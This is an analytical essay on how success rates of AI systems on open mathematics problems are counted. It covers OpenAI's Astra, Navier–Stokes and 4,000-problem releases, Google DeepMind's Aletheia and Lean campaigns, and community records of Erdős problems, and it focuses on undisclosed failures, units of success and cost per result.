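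The researchers also said that they filtered the output by having the model check its own proof, then showing it to two mathematicians at the company, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke. Sawhney first said the proof was definitely wrong. His colleague Lijie Chen didn't believe him, guessing that Sawhney had looked at it for five or ten minutes, and Sawhney later put the chance that it was right at 50%. The two mathematicians became more convinced only after a day without finding a mistake. Human reviewers thus came close to rejecting a correct proof of a famous conjecture, and they might not have given a proof of some obscure statement a second reading.

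OpenAI released the proof and an abridged version of the model's reasoning, but its announcement did not include the prompt or the cost. Soon afterwards Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the generally available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture if he gave it a small hint. Missing attempts can therefore also make models look less capable than they are. Nobody knew that a public model was close to solving a well-known problem, because nobody had asked it in the right way.

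### Ten results and $2,000, August 2026

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a list of results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. The results included better upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about certain groups, and solutions to three more Erdős problems. People at OpenAI prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote every argument in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript runs to 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no placeholders for missing steps.

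OpenAI called the list "a selection of ten results" but did not say whether it had selected them from a larger number of successes or how many problems it had tried. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, gave part of the answer in a reply quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*: "yes we did try other major problems without success". Brown added that OpenAI had not yet solved any of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. He also said that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could spend far more.

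That shows that there were failures, but not how many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called the denominator the missing number. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that Astra had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures OpenAI tried, which would mean OpenAI tried at least 200 and perhaps 1,000 or more. His only data was Brown's remark.

OpenAI said that the tokens (words and word-pieces that a model reads and writes) needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total, or an average of $200 each. It based this figure on its prices for Sol, a different model that was already on sale. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, mistook the $2,000 total for the cost per problem. He also pointed out that there was no news of problems on which OpenAI had spent the money and found nothing, and he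 asked for the prompts. Anthropic had quoted some of its prompts a few days earlier, when it reported cryptographic weaknesses that its model had found for about $100,000 in tokens. In one, the user told the model "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

Senén Barro, a professor at the University of Santiago de Compostela, compared the $2,000 to a lottery win in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. Someone who wins €20,000 has done very well if he bought one €20 ticket, but less well if he bought €5,000 worth. Barro added that failed attempts don't make the proofs less valuable. They do raise the cost per result, possibly by a lot. If OpenAI tried 200 problems at $200 each, each of the ten results cost $4,000 on average. If it tried 1,000, each cost $20,000. The true figure could be higher still, because a successful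 run can stop when it finds a proof, while an unsuccessful one continues until its budget is gone.

### "No progress" for a decade

Readers who don't know about the failures or how the problems were chosen have to rely on the company's description of how hard the solved problems were. OpenAI said the August problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports what happened when specialists read the manuscript.

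The sphere-packing result depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. Miller said that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own, which he called a sign of research misconduct. Another result showed that some groups are not "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can't approximate them in a particular way. Its key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, argued that these papers showed that mathematicians had not reached a standstill. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work, and he blamed the publicity. OpenAI then changed its wording. A spokesperson said that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results and planned small updates to the paper.

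Most readers would have taken the original wording to mean that people had tried for a decade and got nowhere, which made the problems seem harder to solve than they were. Read literally, the wording was hard to refute, because a paper can supply a decisive tool without improving the main result, and two of the three papers in question were already ten years old. Willison repeated the phrase on the day of the announcement, before any specialist could have read 249 pages.

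The number of years a problem has been open is a weak measure of its difficulty, because it includes years when nobody worked on it. An anonymous poster quoted by thezvi joked that AI results look devastating in other people's fields, but that in your own field the AI has only beaten the one person who seriously tried the problem in the past ten years.

In his part of the Alon and colleagues paper, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers sketches an alternative way to measure a proof's difficulty. It uses the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. If the shortest adequate set of hints takes k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is something like 2^k + t, where 2^k is the number of k-bit sequences that an expert without the hints would have to search. His three hints for the unit distance problem are to look for a counterexample, to generalise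 the best known construction, and to try a sequence of number systems of increasing degree while keeping certain prime factors bounded in size. Gowers calls this wild speculation, and the three hints may not be enough. Still, he suspects that the full list would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a closely related Erdős conjecture. By this measure, a problem can go unsolved for 80 years and still have a fairly accessible solution.

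The first hint helped more than it appears to, because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little but never considered trying to disprove it. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto briefly considered an approach similar to the model's, but dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. AI systems can make many such attempts, so a list of their successes will contain a disproportionate number of problems with a short solution in an unpopular direction. A reader can't assume that the next famous problem has one.

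### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can develop. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the proof came from an internal model that the company called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", and that the effort had begun only on 1 September.

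OpenAI's run reportedly lasted 88 hours, with about 10,000 agents working at once, and produced 130 billion output tokens. These figures are unusually specific, but they don't determine how many attempts OpenAI made. If every agent worked alone on the whole problem and one succeeded, OpenAI made 10,000 attempts with a success rate of 0.01%. If the agents divided the work and shared results, OpenAI made one successful attempt with a very large budget.

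At a hypothetical price of $10 per million output tokens, the Navier–Stokes run would have cost $1.3 million, while the $2,000 quoted in August would have bought 200 million tokens for all ten problems. At that price, OpenAI used 650 times as many tokens on Navier–Stokes as on the August solutions combined, so the two announcements describe very different ways of using a model.

Brown said in August that no Millennium Prize problem had fallen "yet", which suggests that OpenAI had already tried some of them. If Navier–Stokes was one, the September success followed earlier failures with a weaker model or a smaller budget. The dates and token counts for the successful run don't show whether there were earlier failures.

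The announcement also led to a dispute over credit, because outside mathematicians had unpublished research on the problem. One participant made allegations about private conversations with OpenAI, which the company disputes, and TNW warns readers not to treat them as established. The dispute also matters for the success rate. If a team chooses a problem because it knows the problem is close to being solved, its success is weaker evidence of how the system would do on a problem chosen without that knowledge. This holds even if everyone in the dispute accepts the model's ability. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had issued a statement about the episode, wrote that a far bigger story was "the sheer magnitude of what frontier models can now do", as quoted in Scientific American.

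### How the disclosures compare

Some other teams that published results in the same months disclosed how many problems they had attempted. Quanta Magazine reports that the Google DeepMind team that resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems announced the total in May, along with a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic gave OpenAI's ten problems to Claude Fable 5, the public model with which he had found the Jacobian counterexample. It solved five in 24 hours. He said that it had worked autonomously, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

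| Result | Disclosed | Still needed for a success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unit distance, May | Success rate on this one problem at several budgets | Number of problems in the collection |
| Google DeepMind, nine formal statements, May | 353 tried, a few hundred dollars each | Nothing, for the share of statements resolved |
| OpenAI, ten results, August | Token price of the solutions; that other problems failed | Number of problems and attempts |
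| Alpöge with Claude Fable 5, five of the same ten, August | Ten tried, 24 hours, type of prompt | Number of attempts at each problem |
| OpenAI, Navier–Stokes, September | Agents, tokens and hours | Whether the agents worked independently; any earlier attempts |

Counting announcements can also mislead, because the same result may be announced more than once. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it credited the model with resolving or making "substantial progress" on decades-old problems. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists the fields as high-dimensional geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, lattice cryptography and combinatorics. All six were on the August list, so these are probably the same results.

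### What a single success proves

A single success is a good reply to most complaints that the total number of attempts is unreported. Many people doubted that an AI system could solve a famous open problem by itself, and one such solution proves them wrong, however many failures were hidden.

The unit distance result is a strong case. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. On 16 April, Bloom included it in a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems are trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, and the unit distance result came about a month later. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals. None of these judgements depends on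 how many other problems were in OpenAI's collection.

In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at 3:1 odds in Besiroglu's favour, that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals*, at a computing cost of at most $100,000 each. According to thezvi, Litt conceded after the August announcement. He noted that no such paper had appeared yet, but said it was clearly a matter of time.

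The first part of the bet is about whether AI can do something at all, so it doesn't depend on how many problems OpenAI tried. The second part is about cost, which does depend on that number, but a rough limit is enough. At $200 per problem, OpenAI would have had to try more than 5,000 problems to push the average cost of its ten results above $100,000. Failed problems may have cost more than $200, but Brown said OpenAI didn't spend much on each, so the total probably didn't come close to $1 million.

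Once people accept that AI can solve such problems, their remaining disagreements are mostly about degree. Gowers thinks nobody is likely to find something that human mathematicians can do and AI models can't do at all, but that it may be possible to show that humans still do some things much more efficiently. Measuring efficiency requires counting failed attempts as well as successes.

### Reliability, cost and trend

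A mathematician deciding whether to give a system her own problem can learn little from the announcements about how likely it is to succeed. The rate of about 50% applies to the unit distance problem, and the ten August problems have a solution rate of 100% because only solved problems were listed. Litt observes in the Alon and colleagues paper that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some portion of them. The mathematician would need to know how large that portion is. Jiang and colleagues survey a selection of AI research results and deliberately do not derive a success rate for the field from them.

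Cost estimates can also leave out failures. OpenAI's $200 is the cost per solution, while Google DeepMind's "few hundred dollars" is the cost per problem, whether or not it was solved. If each of Google DeepMind's 353 problems cost $300, its nine resolved statements cost about $11,800 each. Counting failures might raise OpenAI's figure as much or hardly at all, depending on how many problems Astra failed to solve.

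A rising count of announced results does not by itself show that a system has improved. OpenAI announced one major result in May and ten in August, but a system that solves one problem in 50 would, on average, produce the same counts if the company tried 50 problems in spring and 500 in summer. The models did improve, and there is better evidence for that than the count. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem on quantum games was the starting point for one of the August proofs, had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem about a month earlier, and it made little progress. That is one attempt on one problem, with a different prompt and perhaps a different budget, but it compares two models on the same task. Solving a Millennium Prize problem in September also extended the range of what AI had done. It is unclear how much of that result was due to the model and how much to the 130 billion tokens used, but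 OpenAI could find out by giving Astra the same budget.

### Comparing models on a list that one of them made

Alpöge's rerun led some commentators to conclude that Astra was nothing special. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, mocked OpenAI for having no control group. The mathematician Elliot Glazer wrote that the ten results came from a concerted effort to get the most out of the model, and that Sol could have achieved some of them. thezvi instead argued that a weaker model can often solve a problem once someone has shown that it is worth trying, and that the rerun is mainly a reason to rate Fable more highly.

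A list made from one system's successes favours that system, so a second system that solves only five of the ten problems may be equally capable. Suppose a long list contains 20 problems that each system has an even chance of solving, and neither system can solve the rest. The first system solves about ten, and its owner publishes those. The second system, tested on the published ten, solves about five. If the second company had gone first, the scores would have been reversed. The example doesn't show that Fable and Astra are equally capable, since Fable may have had many attempts at each problem and Alpöge knew that all ten had solutions.

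Marcus asks in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* whether OpenAI's real advance was discovering which open problems could be solved by this kind of search. That would be useful, but different from building a better mathematician. Running Astra, Sol and Fable with equal budgets on every problem OpenAI tried before August could distinguish the two. It could also reveal problems that Fable can solve and Astra can't, which are missing from the published ten because Astra solved all of those.

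## Large campaigns that report how many problems were tried

Some AI teams have tried hundreds or thousands of open problems and published the total. Google DeepMind reported trying 700 Erdős problems in a December 2025 campaign and 353 formal statements in a campaign it reported in May 2026. In October 2026 OpenAI reported trying about 4,000 problems. Most AI announcements had left out this total, but calculating a success rate also requires counting successes in the same unit. This is difficult because one problem can have several formal statements, and one result can settle half a problem, settle two problems at once, or fill three manuscripts.

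### Six rates from 700 problems

Feng and colleagues published a count for each stage of the first campaign. Their agent, Aletheia, writes a proof, checks it and revises it in a loop, as *Bolzano* (2026) explains in comparing such systems. One attempt can therefore contain many drafts, and the campaign's rates describe the whole agent rather than a single answer from the Gemini model inside it.

Experts graded 200 of the 212 answers that Aletheia's verifier accepted. They found 137 flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 addressed the intended problem. In the final count reported by Jiang and colleagues, five of those 13 solutions seemed to be new, and the team found earlier solutions in the literature for the other eight problems.

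| Successes / total | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 212 / 700 | 30% | How often the agent was satisfied with its own answer |
| 63 / 200 | 32% | How often a graded answer was a valid proof of something |
| 63 / 700 | 9.0% | How often the agent proved the statement under some reading |
| 13 / 200 | 6.5% | How often a graded answer addressed the intended problem |
| 13 / 700 | 1.9% | How often the campaign showed that a problem listed as open had a solution |
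| 5 / 700 | 0.7% | How often the agent found a solution that seemed new |

All six rates come from the same data, and each is useful to some readers. The 6.5% is useful to a mathematician who has just received one of the accepted answers, because it is roughly the chance that the answer will be worth reading. The 0.7% is the better starting point for someone who plans to run the agent on another list of unsolved problems. The 30% is very weak evidence of mathematical success, since most of the answers that satisfied the agent were wrong.

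The 1.9% combines success at solving open problems with success at recovering forgotten solutions. The campaign found that eight of the 13 problems had already been solved. Removing those eight leaves five solutions to 692 problems, or 0.7%. The rate at which the team and its agent recovered forgotten solutions can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many problems on the list had one. The campaign may have found nearly all of them or only a small share.

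Fifty answers were technically correct but did not solve the intended problem. Feng and colleagues explain that many of these were mathematically empty, because the agent had misread the statement or the notation was ambiguous. A carelessly worded problem can have a trivial answer that no specialist would have considered. Whether such an answer is a failure depends on what one is testing. The agent proved something, and whoever wrote the problem down is partly to blame, but the intended problem remains open. Counting these answers as successes raises the success rate from 1.9% to 9.0%.

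The 12 ungraded answers matter less, because even if all of them had addressed the intended problem, the total would have risen only from 13 to 25, or 3.6% of the 700.

The other 488 problems are a larger source of uncertainty, because the experts graded only answers the verifier had accepted. Any correct proof that the verifier rejected counts as a failure in every row of the table. A modest amount of extra grading could have bounded the number of missed proofs. If experts had read rejected answers to 100 of these problems, picked at random, and found no correct proof, then by the 3/n rule at most about 3% of the 488, or about 15 problems, would plausibly have had one. That is still more than the 13 the campaign reported.

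Sources also differ slightly on the number of new solutions. Feng and colleagues count five, while Google DeepMind (2026) and the company's technical paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), credit the same campaign with autonomous solutions to four open questions. Counting four instead of five lowers the rate from 0.7% to 0.6%. Chance adds more uncertainty than this difference because there were so few successes. If the outcomes on different problems were independent, an agent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 1.7% could plausibly have produced five new solutions in 700 problems.

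A rate also gives every success the same weight. Google DeepMind reports that the solution to Erdős problem 1051 helped lead to a more general theorem and a research paper, but most solved problems don't lead to either. Feng and colleagues think the right expert could have quickly solved most of the problems the campaign resolved. Their 0.7% is therefore mainly a success rate for problems that had received little attention, and it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on problems that specialists had tried hard to solve.

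### Nine statements, seven problems, four settled

Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who ran the second campaign, required every proof to be written in Lean, so experts did not have to discard flawed arguments afterwards, which was the largest loss in the first campaign. The team resolved nine statements, a rate of 2.5%. But Adamczewski and Bloom count only seven Erdős problems among the nine. They consider four settled beyond doubt, and whether a fifth is settled depends on the meaning of "density".

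Dividing the four settled problems by the 353 statements gives 1.1%, which understates the share of problems settled if some problems have several statements. Contributors who translate a problem into Lean may write a separate statement for each of its parts, or add a weaker variant that seems easier to prove. A problem with three statements gives the agent three chances to succeed, but proving the weakest may leave the original question open. If the whole list had the same ratio of statements to problems as the resolved part, nine to seven, the 353 statements would cover about 275 problems. The agent would then have settled 1.5% of them, or 1.8% counting the doubtful fifth problem, though applying that ratio to the whole list is a guess.

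The cost per success also depends on what counts as a success. At the hypothetical $300 per statement, it would be about $11,800 for each resolved statement and about $26,500 for each of the four problems settled beyond doubt.

The second campaign lost fewer of its correct proofs to misreadings than the first. In the first, 13 of 63 technically correct answers addressed the intended problem, compared with four or five of seven in the second. This is probably because Aletheia, in the first campaign, had to interpret the English problem statements by itself, whereas in the second a person had already interpreted them and written them in Lean. That person's work contributed to the 2.5%, and an agent that starts from the English text won't benefit from it.

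The need for translation also shaped the list. The 353 problems included only those that somebody had translated, and problems that need few definitions are easier to translate. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes its library of unproved statements in Lean as "open and evolving". A success rate on such a collection needs a date, since somebody may correct a faulty statement or add 50 new ones the following week.

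The same team also tested its agent on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, where mathematicians record sequences such as the primes, along with unproved observations about them. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a later benchmark built on the same conjectures, Tsoukalas and colleagues began with 2,649 open conjectures and had Gemini pick 500 that were non-trivial and interesting, but also "not famous open problems, and good candidates for automated theorem-proving". Another Gemini-based agent translated them into Lean. The benchmark excludes eight for technical reasons, which leaves 492.

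A success rate on the 492 conjectures is based on a complete and honest total, but it applies only to the fifth of the encyclopedia's 2,649 conjectures that a language model had judged suitable for a machine to prove. If the rest are harder for such a system, its rate on the whole encyclopedia is lower. The minimum is the number of proofs divided by 2,649, which is 5.4 times smaller than the rate on the 492. Only a test on the unselected conjectures would show how much higher the true rate is.

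According to *OEIS Open*, formal statements of these conjectures are less likely to be wrong than those of Erdős problems, because the conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. They leave less room for disputed words such as "density". A perfect score may still be impossible, because a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms and so have no proof or disproof in Lean.

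Some totals count attempts rather than problems. *Bolzano* describes a system that its developers first tried on eight problems, with experts checking the proofs. They then automated the process, using software to extract open questions from research papers and try to answer them without individual human steering, and they report 3,800 attempts in four experiments. A total of 3,800 attempts could mean 3,800 questions tried once or 950 questions tried four times each. If 38 questions had been answered, the success rate per question would be 1% in the first case and 4% in the second.

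### About 4,000 problems and 372 families

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released the largest collection of AI-written mathematics so far. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes a broad range of results from an internal model and promises statistics on how many problems the model attempted. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. This is the largest stated total of the three campaigns, and OpenAI deserves credit for giving it, which it did not do for its August list of ten results.

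OpenAI's release contains 372 *families* of one or more related manuscripts, and some families make progress on a problem without solving it. Dividing 372 by the 4,000 problems posed to the model gives 9.3%, but this isn't a solve rate. Accounts of the release differ on what the 372 are. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, write that the model claimed to solve 372 of the 4,000 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) also calls 372 a number of problems. TechSpot describes it as the number of groups into which OpenAI organised its results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes it as the number of results that "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems.

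Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 (about 234) and solutions of special cases for another 27% (about 100). The remaining 37 or so fall into neither category.

| What counts as a success | Number | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A manuscript | 722 | 18% |
| A family of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A family with a full solution or special cases | about 335 | 8.4% |
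| A family with a full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |

The top row is a poor measure of success, because writing up each theorem in two papers would double it. The bottom row is closest to what most people mean by solving a problem. OpenAI's rounding of the total doesn't affect it much, since it would be 6.2% with 3,800 problems and 5.6% with 4,200.

Even the 5.9% is a number of families divided by a number of problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a web page by a reader of the release, lists the families in several fields, including one called "The Courtade–Kumar and Hellinger conjectures". If OpenAI posed these as two problems, the family counts as one success in the numerator and two problems in the denominator. If the 234 fully solved families covered 300 of the posed problems, the rate would be 7.5%. The 5.9% could also be too high, because a model working on one problem may prove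 something about a neighbouring one that nobody asked about. For the same reason, subtracting 372 from 4,000 doesn't give the number of problems on which the model failed.

Manuscripts are also a poor unit for comparing fields. The same page reports 40 families with 73 papers in theoretical computer science, and 37 families with 50 papers in combinatorics. The model's output in computer science was therefore 46% larger than in combinatorics when measured in papers, but only 8% larger when measured in families.

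Whether a solution is full can depend on the problem's wording. One family shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane if any two points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. Mathematicians have long known that seven are enough. The model's result therefore settles whether five colours are enough, but leaves six and seven as possible answers to how many are needed.

The most celebrated result in the release raises the same difficulty. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously been unable to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted by TechSpot, wrote that a human who did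 this would receive an instant Fields Medal. But the result only partially answers the Riemann hypothesis. A rate that counts only full solutions can therefore leave out the best work in a collection while including a minor conjecture that the model solved in an hour.

### Selection before and after the 4,000

OpenAI chose 4,000 problems, which Leech and colleagues call major open problems. Readers could check that description, and recalculate the success rate by field or difficulty, if they had a list of every problem posed and its outcome. Without the list, the total only sets an upper limit on how far the company could have searched. It doesn't show whether the failures were spread evenly or whether the model solved a third of the problems in one field and almost none in another.

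According to Leech and colleagues, the release includes apparent proofs of 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as listed in an outside ranking made by AI. That is 18%, about three times the 5.9%, although one would expect a lower rate on the most important problems. OpenAI may have spent more computing on them, or the people who matched results to the ranking may have been generous about what counts as a proof. Importance and difficulty may also be less closely related for an AI system than for people. Knowing the outcomes of all 4,000 problems would help decide between these explanations.

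OpenAI also selected results after the runs, when it organized the model's outputs into families and decided which were good enough to release. The true success rate is higher than the published figures imply if OpenAI's checks rejected some correct proofs or if it held some results back, and lower if the checks let through wrong proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", so OpenAI evidently did not wait until it was certain of every paper.

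The campaigns' success rates are not directly comparable. Aletheia produced new solutions to 0.7% of its problems in December 2025, and OpenAI's model produced full solutions to 5.9% of its problems in October 2026. The later model was certainly much stronger, but the results themselves are better evidence of that than the two percentages, because the campaigns had different problems and budgets. Aletheia's failures also included answers that experts had read and rejected, while many of OpenAI's successes had not yet been through a comparable reading. Leech and colleagues mention another comparison that appears to point in the opposite direction, from 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement to 9.3%. That fall would be alarming if the two lists had been equally hard, but the more natural explanation is that OpenAI went on to try a much longer and harder list.

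### Lean proofs, withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI put Lean versions of many of the proofs in its repository and said it would add more. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports Lean versions of 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, or 42%. That figure is a share of manuscripts, but Leech and colleagues quote it in a list of facts about the 372 problems, so a reader could easily misread it as meaning that 42% of the problems, about 156, have Lean proofs.

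The 300 may also come from fewer than 300 of the 372 families, since a family with three formalised papers may be counted three times. Only about 234 families were fully solved, so either some families have several formalised results, or at least about 66 of the 300 come from families that did not fully solve their problem, or both. The two percentages aren't enough to calculate the most useful figure here, the number of fully solved problems with a Lean proof of the full statement.

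Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original ones. Some statements take much more work to check than others. The formal statement of the zeta function theorem is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function already in Lean's main library, so a specialist can check it in minutes. A statement about objects not in the library may depend on hundreds of lines of new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

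The manuscripts without Lean proofs have to be checked by ordinary reading. On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which reduced the total from 722 to 719. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had also repaired 14 others by 10 October, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

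Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, had been corrected or withdrawn. This figure counts only the mistakes that somebody had found within four days, in papers of up to 199 pages, so it is not an error rate. The rate among manuscripts that readers had examined with any care by then would be 2.4% if they had examined all 722, but 24% if they had examined only a tenth and all 17 problems were in that tenth. The number of manuscripts that someone has read in full is also unreported, and it will grow for years.

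The three withdrawals also show that the successes are not independent, because a single sign error caused all three. The collection contains a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when they wrote. Four further papers cite the result on the zeta function. Unless a Lean proof covers the whole chain, a mistake in a widely used paper could lower the count of successes by several at once, and the ordinary margin of error for 234 successes out of 4,000, which is less than one percentage point, would be much too narrow.

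### Three hours for the average result

According to OpenAI's page, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer version. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this amounts to 1 million to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier produced 130 billion tokens, at least 6,500 times as many.

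The average covers only the results, not every problem tried. If each of the 4,000 problems had cost that average, the campaign would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or between about $1,700 and $17,000 for each fully solved family. The true figures would be higher if failed runs cost more than successful ones, or if OpenAI tried some problems several times. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) relays the company's claim that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, but a single prompt can be run more than once.

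An average can also hide a few very large runs. Leech and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that the theorem about the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, and infer that the theorem needed far more than three hours. A single 300-hour run among the 372 results would add only 0.8 hours to the average. The median, or a list of the computing used for each result, would show how much a typical success needed and whether the most impressive ones needed a hundred times more.

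The prompts would help show how much the model had been told. OpenAI released them for ten results, under 3% of the families, along with summaries of the model's reasoning on those ten. OpenAI chose which ones to release. If it had drawn ten at random and a reader had found no mathematical hints in any of them, the reader could have concluded that at most about a quarter of all the prompts contained hints. Ten prompts chosen by the company don't support that conclusion, even if none of them contains hints.

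### What mathematicians asked for

Before publishing, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group had collected the views of hundreds of researchers and issued guidelines a week earlier. OpenAI says it drew on the guidelines for the release, and it set up procedures for correcting papers and citations. It declined one of the group's requests, that AI developers "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", saying it was important to continue evaluating its internal models on mathematics.

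Much of the mathematicians' concern is about understanding rather than success rates. TechSpot describes an open letter, signed by more than two dozen Fields medallists, warning that the rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research. Some researchers doubt that they can build on the new results without access to the model that found them. With access, mathematicians could also choose a list of problems, fix a budget and measure the success rate themselves, without needing to ask a company how many of its runs had failed.

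Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, describe OpenAI's write-ups as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations, and invite everyone from students to professors to help revise them. Citations affect the success rate as well as who gets credit. Feng and colleagues found earlier solutions to eight of their 13 problems. The share is probably much lower for OpenAI's problems, because specialists would have known if someone had already solved a famous problem. But when a paper omits work it relies on, readers can't easily judge whether the model did most of the proof or only the last step.

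Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on the solved problems, because the proofs are public and will contaminate the training data of later models. The problems that OpenAI's model failed to solve don't have this defect. A dated list of them, with the budget spent on each, would be more useful for measuring progress than another 372 results, because anyone could test the next model on problems that a strong system had tried and failed to solve.

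## Community records and counts of published papers

Most attempts to solve open problems with AI take place outside campaigns like these. Students, hobbyists and professional mathematicians work with their own AI subscriptions, and nobody assigns the problems or collects the failures. The only records are what people choose to make public, such as forum posts, entries in shared lists or papers. A count of these records therefore includes most of the successes but few of the failures.

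### The wiki of AI contributions

Tao started a wiki page where volunteers recorded what AI tools had contributed to the Erdős problems. They have stopped updating it, and its latest data are from 30 June 2026. Jiang and colleagues, including Tao, counted the distinct problems in each category.

| Category | Problems | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | 57 | No significant human involvement, and no comparable literature found |
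| AI alongside literature | 24 | No significant human involvement, but comparable literature found afterwards |
| AI building on literature | 37 | No significant human involvement, with comparable literature known beforehand |
| Human–AI collaboration | 116 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | AI-assisted searches for earlier work |
| Formalization | 184 | Proofs or results written in a language that a computer can check |
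| Rewriting | 9 | Help with exposition |
| Computation | 3 | Help with calculations |

The column adds up to 507, but it covers fewer problems than that because the categories overlap. For example, one person may find a proof with AI, and another may then have it formalised. The entries also mix full solutions with partial, incorrect and unverified ones, so even the 57 is not a count of problems that AI solved alone.

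Dividing 57 by the roughly 650 open problems on Bloom's site gives 8.8%. This figure is closer to the share of problems solved within k attempts than to a success rate per attempt, and k is unknown, varies from problem to problem and covers several models. A problem is missing from the standalone category whether nobody tried it or 400 people tried and failed. Volunteers were also more likely to hear about a success than a failure and to think it worth adding.

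The first two rows show how provisional the counts are. If no problem is in both rows, AI worked largely alone on 81 problems for which nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand. Someone later found comparable literature for 24 of them (30%). More of the remaining 57 may have to be reclassified as people find more old papers, even if every proof is correct.

The wiki is better evidence of what people used AI for. Early in 2026, Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through literature searches. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input. A headline could accurately have used either number. Quanta Magazine counts 111 problems that had already gone from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, including some that mathematicians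 had solved years earlier.

### A database that includes failures

In January 2026 Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician, and Mehmet Mars Seven set out to record failures as well as successes. Their website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, collects language models' attempts at Erdős problems and at questions from MathOverflow, a forum for professional mathematicians. Anyone can submit an attempt, but it must come from a leading model, such as GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini Deep Think or Claude Opus 4.5.

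On this site, "solved" means only that the model claimed a solution. Community reviewers can then label the output incorrect, partial, plausible or accepted. They have separate labels for answers that are already known, that follow trivially from known results, or that fit the wording but miss the intended problem.

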